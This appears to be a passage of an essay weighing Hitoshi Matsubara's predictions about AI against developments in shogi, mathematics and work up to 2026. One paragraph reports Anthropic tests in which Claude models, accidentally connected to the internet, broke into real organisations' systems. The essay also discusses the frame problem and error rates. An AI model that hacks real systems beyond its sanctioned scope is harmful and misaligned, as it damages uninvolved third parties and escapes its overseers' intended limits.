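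Mathematics is the best test of extrapolation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July somebody had used another model, Fable, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to check and very unlikely to have come from brute force. Neither result was in any collection of existing proofs, so AI can now go well beyond the examples it learned from.

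Matsubara's remark about haiku, that AI does well where results are easy to evaluate, predicts AI's later progress better than his more prominent argument about limited range. Mathematics has clear rules but no limit on the ideas that may help with a proof, and AI succeeded there anyway because a proof or a counterexample can be checked.

Machines still handle exceptions poorly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on tests in which its Claude models had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the network as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and in three cases they broke into the systems of real organisations. A model recognised that the target was real and stopped without prompting only in the most recent case, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted in Constellation Research's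 *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Matsubara had this kind of failure in mind, in which the situation differs from the instructions and the model does not adjust. Anthropic found the three cases among 141,006 test runs, but that total includes every run in which a model could have gone online. Few of these may have involved a real target, so the error rate when one was involved could be higher than one in 47,000.

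The same incidents bear on the frame problem, since the models failed to give enough weight to the fact that mattered most. But the people who ran the tests had also overlooked the connection to the internet. Matsubara and Hasida (1989) had argued in *Partiality of Information and Unsolvability of the Frame Problem* that people cannot solve the frame problem either. People never consider everything, which sometimes leads them to make mistakes, but Matsubara and Hasida thought it also made human intelligence flexible. The philosopher Ryo Haji argued instead, in *「フレーム問題」の解消* ("Dissolving the Frame Problem"), that people have no frame problem and that it is peculiar to AI research.

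If Matsubara was right in 1989, solving the frame problem is not a condition of matching people, and he should not have listed it as one in 2018. The useful comparison is how often people and machines overlook something important, which nobody has measured well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to measure it in 13 language models. Each model was given ten facts about a city, such as a building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom in a park. It had to plan a route to a library, then revise the route after a path closed. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.6 points out of 60. But another language model marked the answers, no people took the test, and the ten facts came in a numbered list, which made the problem easier because someone had already decided what might be relevant.

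Oka's other task, which touches on meaning, asked the models to invent a story about a "kluben", an imaginary object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and o3 averaged 56.6. This is far beyond Matsubara's story program, which needed people to supply the plot. Matsubara never defined understanding. The leading models have a good deal of it if it means using words sensibly in new situations, but no written test could settle the matter if it requires experience of warmth and light. In 2016 he said he believed that AI would one day understand literature better than people do.

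It is harder to judge whether machines can create new values. The shogi programs slightly changed professionals' taste in openings, but the players adopted the new openings because they won games, so the underlying standard stayed the same. Mathematicians had likewise decided that Erdős's problem was worth solving long before a machine solved it. None of these successes involved a machine persuading people to care about something new.

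Matsubara's point about motivation still holds, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Claude broke into real companies because people had set it a task and left the method open, and the incidents can be explained without supposing it had a desire of its own. A machine can pursue a goal persistently, and do damage along the way, without wanting anything the way a novelist wants to write.

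## What did he think people should learn from the players' defeats?

Matsubara thought that what was happening to shogi and Go players would later happen in most professions, so everyone else could learn by watching them. He expected people to resent the machines at first, then share the work with them and improve. This is roughly what happened in shogi. But shogi players are protected in a way that most workers aren't, because their audience pays to watch people play and the rules keep machines out.

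### Why losing hurts

In his 2017 slides, Matsubara asked why losing to a machine at shogi should feel any different when nobody minds that a car is faster than the best sprinter over 100 metres. He answered that people have always lost physical contests, to animals as well as machines, but had never lost to anything in intelligence.

Some people complained in 2010 that it was unfair to set four programs against Shimizu. By Matsubara's account of that match, about half the reactions expressed surprise that Akara had won, and half treated the win as expected. The defeats in the Denō-sen caused more bitterness. According to his 2015 slides, angry comments flooded the losing professionals' blogs, many from people who did not follow shogi. People had known that a program would win one day, but they still found it hard to accept.

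The comparison with the sprinter leaves out livelihoods, which cars threatened for coachmen but not for sprinters. Matsubara's own slides mention the Luddites, who smashed machines that were taking over manual work, so people have minded losing to machines at physical tasks when their living was at stake.

Kazuki Kimura, a professional who lectured on AI in January 2018, described this kind of fear. He recalled how tense Watanabe looked in his 2007 game against a program. Programs were already strong in the endgame, so a player had to build a lead before then, and he also dreaded losing so shamefully that he would want to disappear. Kimura thought this pressure made players too cautious. After the Meijin's defeat, he still worried that sponsors would abandon human tournaments because the strongest player was now a machine.

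Machines had also beaten people in intelligence before, since calculators had long been better at arithmetic. In *揺れ動くアナロジー* ("Shifting Analogies"), Akinori Kubo (2016) explained why this no longer troubles anyone. Whether machines have overtaken people depends on what counts as intelligence, and that changes as people get used to the machines. In the early twentieth century, Americans called vending machines and autopilots "mechanical men", but few people now think they resemble humans.

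Kubo thought that, beyond the AI effect, machines also change how people understand their own skill. In the third Denō-sen, the professional Shinya Sato played the *anaguma*, a formation that buries the king in a corner behind strong defenders. Professionals considered it better than the lighter formation chosen by his opponent, the program Yaneura Ō, but Sato lost. Another professional, Tetsuro Itotani, suggested to Kubo that the *anaguma* works partly by relieving the player of fear, so that he makes fewer mistakes than his opponent. A program has no fear, so Sato gained little from the many moves he had spent building the formation.

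### Avoiding the match

Matsubara warned that this discomfort might lead people in other fields to wait too long to play the decisive match against machines, as Othello's best player had, or to let the machines pass them without ever playing it.

Kimura's account shows why avoiding a match against a computer can be sensible for the people involved. The association's president, Yonenaga, restricted such games in 2005 because a defeat would damage the professionals' reputation and he wanted any match to be a large event with sponsors. Later, a professional preparing for a serious match against a program had to study for months, taking time from the tournaments that paid him, and Kimura did not want to play such a match.

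When experts avoid being compared with machines, it mainly harms other people. Shogi fans missed an exciting match with Habu. In medicine, patients would not know whether a program diagnosed their illness better than their doctor did, and the doctors best placed to arrange a fair comparison would have the most to lose from it. Matsubara's warning therefore matters more outside games.

### From Go to jobs

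In his 2016 interview with *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, Matsubara concluded that since AI had mastered games as complicated as go and shogi, it could largely replace people in many equally complicated jobs.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that complexity determines how hard a job is to automate. This is roughly true of board games, which differ mainly in size. But jobs differ in many other ways, including how clear their rules are, which Matsubara emphasised two years later.

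He also contradicted the premise in the same interview. He was certain that kindergarten and primary-school teachers must remain human because they help to form children's personalities, and he said nothing about how complicated their work was. In an April 2025 lecture to Finance Ministry staff, *人間の概念を変える人工知能* ("AI That Is Changing the Concept of the Human"), he said that early AI researchers had discovered how hard it is to make machines do things people do without effort, such as recognising a plastic bottle. A job that is simple for a person can therefore be harder to automate than Go.

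The conclusion may still be true of many jobs, but the games do not establish it. They give better evidence about work whose results are easy to check, such as computer programming, where anyone can run a program and see whether it works. In 2016 Matsubara mentioned new jobs for programmers as a reason not to fear unemployment, but by 2025 he was telling the Finance Ministry that AI could do his students' programming homework perfectly.

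His other reason was the example of railway stations, where clerks used to punch tickets by hand. Automatic gates now do this, but stations still employ clerks, so the job has changed without disappearing. This shows that an occupation can survive the loss of its main task, but not how many people it will employ. Less than a year later, Matsubara included station staff in a list of the Japanese jobs that AI could most easily replace. The list came from a study by the Nomura Research Institute and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, which put such jobs at 49 per cent of Japan's workforce. The two positions are compatible if the study measured what machines could do and Matsubara was describing what employers actually do, but the survival of the occupation would still not help the clerks whom stations no longer need.

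He was more worried about inequality. He told *Japan SPOTLIGHT* that nobody could still earn a salary at 60 with what they had learned at 20. People who adapted could expect higher pay, while others might fall behind. He wanted the benefits of AI to reach as many people as possible but did not explain how to achieve this.

The experience of shogi professionals suggests that access to AI is not enough on its own. According to Kimura, they used to improve by practising with strong colleagues, which put anyone who lived far from the shogi halls in Tokyo and Osaka at a disadvantage. Now a player anywhere can consult a program stronger than any colleague. But Kimura had already noticed that some professionals improved with AI and others did not, because they accepted its answers without understanding them.

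### Answers without reasons

When Matsubara asked a professional to comment on a tournament between programs, the player asked whether commentary was still needed. People could no longer explain the programs' moves. In his 2018 lecture, Matsubara called this a general problem with AI, whose answers had improved faster than its ability to explain them. A shogi program can win without explaining its moves, he said, but no patient would accept a drug, and no investor would buy a share, on the advice of a machine that gave no reasons.

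Programs are hard to explain even though they can record everything they do. Kimura lost a handicap game to a program in 2005 and was impressed by its log, which showed the moves it had considered and why it had rejected them, whereas human players often forget such details by the end of a game. But the only reasons in the log were the scores of later positions, and each score is a sum of perhaps millions of small numbers, none of which means much on its own.

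Matsubara was too confident that other fields would insist on reasons. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked, because trials had shown that they did. Matsubara himself said in 2025 that securities firms were using AI to decide which shares to trade. A good record can replace an explanation when the results are quick and easy to measure. Reasons matter more when a case is unusual, when harm may take years to appear, or when somebody has to answer for the decision. By 2025 he also thought researchers had made some progress in getting AI to explain itself.

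He also underestimated the need for reasons in shogi. A person who learns from a program needs reasons to win, even though the program doesn't. Habu (2026), in *AIと未知* ("AI and the Unknown"), wrote that even experienced professionals now tend to make mistakes when an opponent leaves the lines they have prepared with AI. He compared this to a helicopter setting a climber down at 1,000 metres and leaving him to find his own way up. A player who had worked out the earlier moves himself would understand the position. Habu recommends learning why a move is good as well as which move to play.

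### People and machines together

Matsubara thought people and computers should stop competing and work together. In 2015 he proposed "advanced shogi", in which each side is a person working with a program, as some chess players had already tried. He expected such a pair to be stronger than either partner alone. By 2018 he was describing the future human as a "person with a smartphone".

Shogi's rules show a problem with this image. In October 2016, three days before Hiroyuki Miura was due to begin his challenge for the Ryūō title, the Japan Shogi Association suspended him on suspicion of using a phone to cheat. Miura, who had lost to GPS Shogi in 2013, denied it. An independent committee later cleared him but concluded that the suspension had been unavoidable. Matsubara reported the case in his slides, along with the new ban on using phones during games. Professional shogi has thus survived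 partly by forbidding the partnership that Matsubara recommends. Accountants can't protect their jobs in this way, because clients don't pay to watch them work without a computer.

His other proposal was *settai* shogi, named after the Japanese custom of entertaining business clients. The program would give anyone, from a beginner to Habu, a thrilling game won or lost by a single move. It would have to work out its opponent's strength from their moves and then play worse without the opponent noticing, which Matsubara considered harder than winning. Fujita and Takeuchi (2024), in *将棋における特徴や平均悪手にみられるAIと人間の差* ("Differences between AI and Humans in Shogi"), later compared the moves of people and programs to help make programs more natural and more fun to play against. Kimura would welcome a program that could teach beginners, many of whom give up because they always lose, but he had recognised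 since 2005 that it could take away professionals' income from lessons.

Matsubara's favourite example of someone learning from AI was Sota Fujii, who won his 29th professional game in a row in June 2017, aged 14. The Japan Times reported that the streak had drawn attention to players' use of AI. In a talk the next year, Matsubara called Fujii an "AI native". He said that young players usually struggle in the opening and middle of the game, but that Fujii had gained experience of both by playing against programs, and that his moves often matched theirs.

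The label is misleading. According to News On Japan's *What AI Cannot Replace* (2026), Fujii first relied mainly on traditional methods and began to train with AI in about 2015 or 2016, when he was already close to turning professional. A better example is Kazuki Yamashita, a professional six years younger who also helps to develop shogi programs and who studied games between computers from about the age of nine. Fujii's career suggests that AI can greatly help a player who has already learned to think for himself, but it isn't evidence of what happens to people who depend on AI from the start.

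### Shogi in 2026

In his 2025 lecture, Matsubara said that players' hostility toward AI lasted from the late 2000s to the mid-2010s, while the two were close in strength, and disappeared once AI was clearly ahead. He expected other fields to go through the same friction. But shogi professionals kept their jobs, which must have made AI easier to accept. Kimura's fear about sponsors has not come true either, and the property company Hulic still sponsors one of Fujii's titles.

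Habu says nearly all professionals now use AI in some way. In *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The Evolution and Frontier of Shogi AI"), Shiba and Noda note that newspapers' broadcasts of games use programs too. Kimura remembers how unpleasant it was when software first contradicted him during a commentary. Since the Meijin's defeat, viewers have accepted that commentators will sometimes be wrong, and many want to hear what a person thinks. At least for games between people, this answers the professional who asked Matsubara whether commentary was necessary.

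Matsubara believes that professionals are stronger than they were ten years ago. This is plausible but hard to test fairly, because the moves are usually graded by a program, which favours players who have memorised a program's openings. One of his examples shows both memorisation and skill. In a title match between Fujii and Takuya Nagase, the first 75 moves followed known lines, and AI had almost established that Fujii, who had moved first, would win if they continued. Nagase therefore left the known lines with a move he hoped Fujii had not studied. A few moves later he attacked one of Fujii's silver generals. Most players would have moved it to safety, but Fujii ignored the threat, attacked and won. Matsubara thinks AI could choose such a move but most people would be too frightened to.

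Some games now include nearly 100 prepared moves, according to News On Japan. Akara's entire game against Shimizu was shorter than that. But players do not simply copy AI. Fujii sometimes explores moves it has not recommended and finds that his intuition was useful. Yamashita pointed out that a program's estimate of winning chances assumes accurate play afterwards, which a person may not manage. In Mitsubishi Electric's *Choose better, not best* (2025), Fujii's teacher Masataka Sugimoto said that AI shows the best move but many professionals prefer a move they themselves believe in.

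These are good reasons for a person to overrule a program when playing another person. They do not show that the person would make the program stronger against another program, which is what Matsubara expected in 2015. To do that, the person would have to correct more mistakes than they introduced, which is unlikely if they cannot explain the program's moves. Akara's voting helped because its four programs were of similar strength. A human partner might still help in rare positions that a program misjudges badly, such as the rings of stones that defeated KataGo at Go.

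Programs have become so strong that games between them are becoming less interesting. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the side moving first won 83.9 per cent of the time in the final league of the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2026. Eight programs took part, which makes only 28 games if each pair met once, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 66 and 93 per cent. But in November, Morooka (2026) reported in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に* ("Shogi AI Has Become Too Strong") that the side moving first won 80 per cent of the time at a computer tournament even with a handicap, and said that such events were becoming difficult to run.

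Matsubara wrote in his 2015 slides that shogi has a winning strategy in theory. These results suggest that the player who moves first may have it, but they cannot prove that such a strategy exists, because the losing programs may have missed a defence. Checkers, the only large game on his list that researchers had solved by then, is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

People make enough mistakes that the outcome of games between them remains uncertain. In October 2026 the 39-year-old Akihito Hirose won a title, ending three years in which two players had held every title, according to *藤井聡太でも伊藤匠でもなく* ("Neither Sota Fujii nor Takumi Ito"), an article in the sports magazine *Number*. Hirose was already an adult when programs caught up with professionals. But preparation can still bring the advantage of moving first into human games, as Nagase found. A player who moves second against a well-prepared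 opponent may have to choose a move because it is unfamiliar, even if AI rates another one higher.
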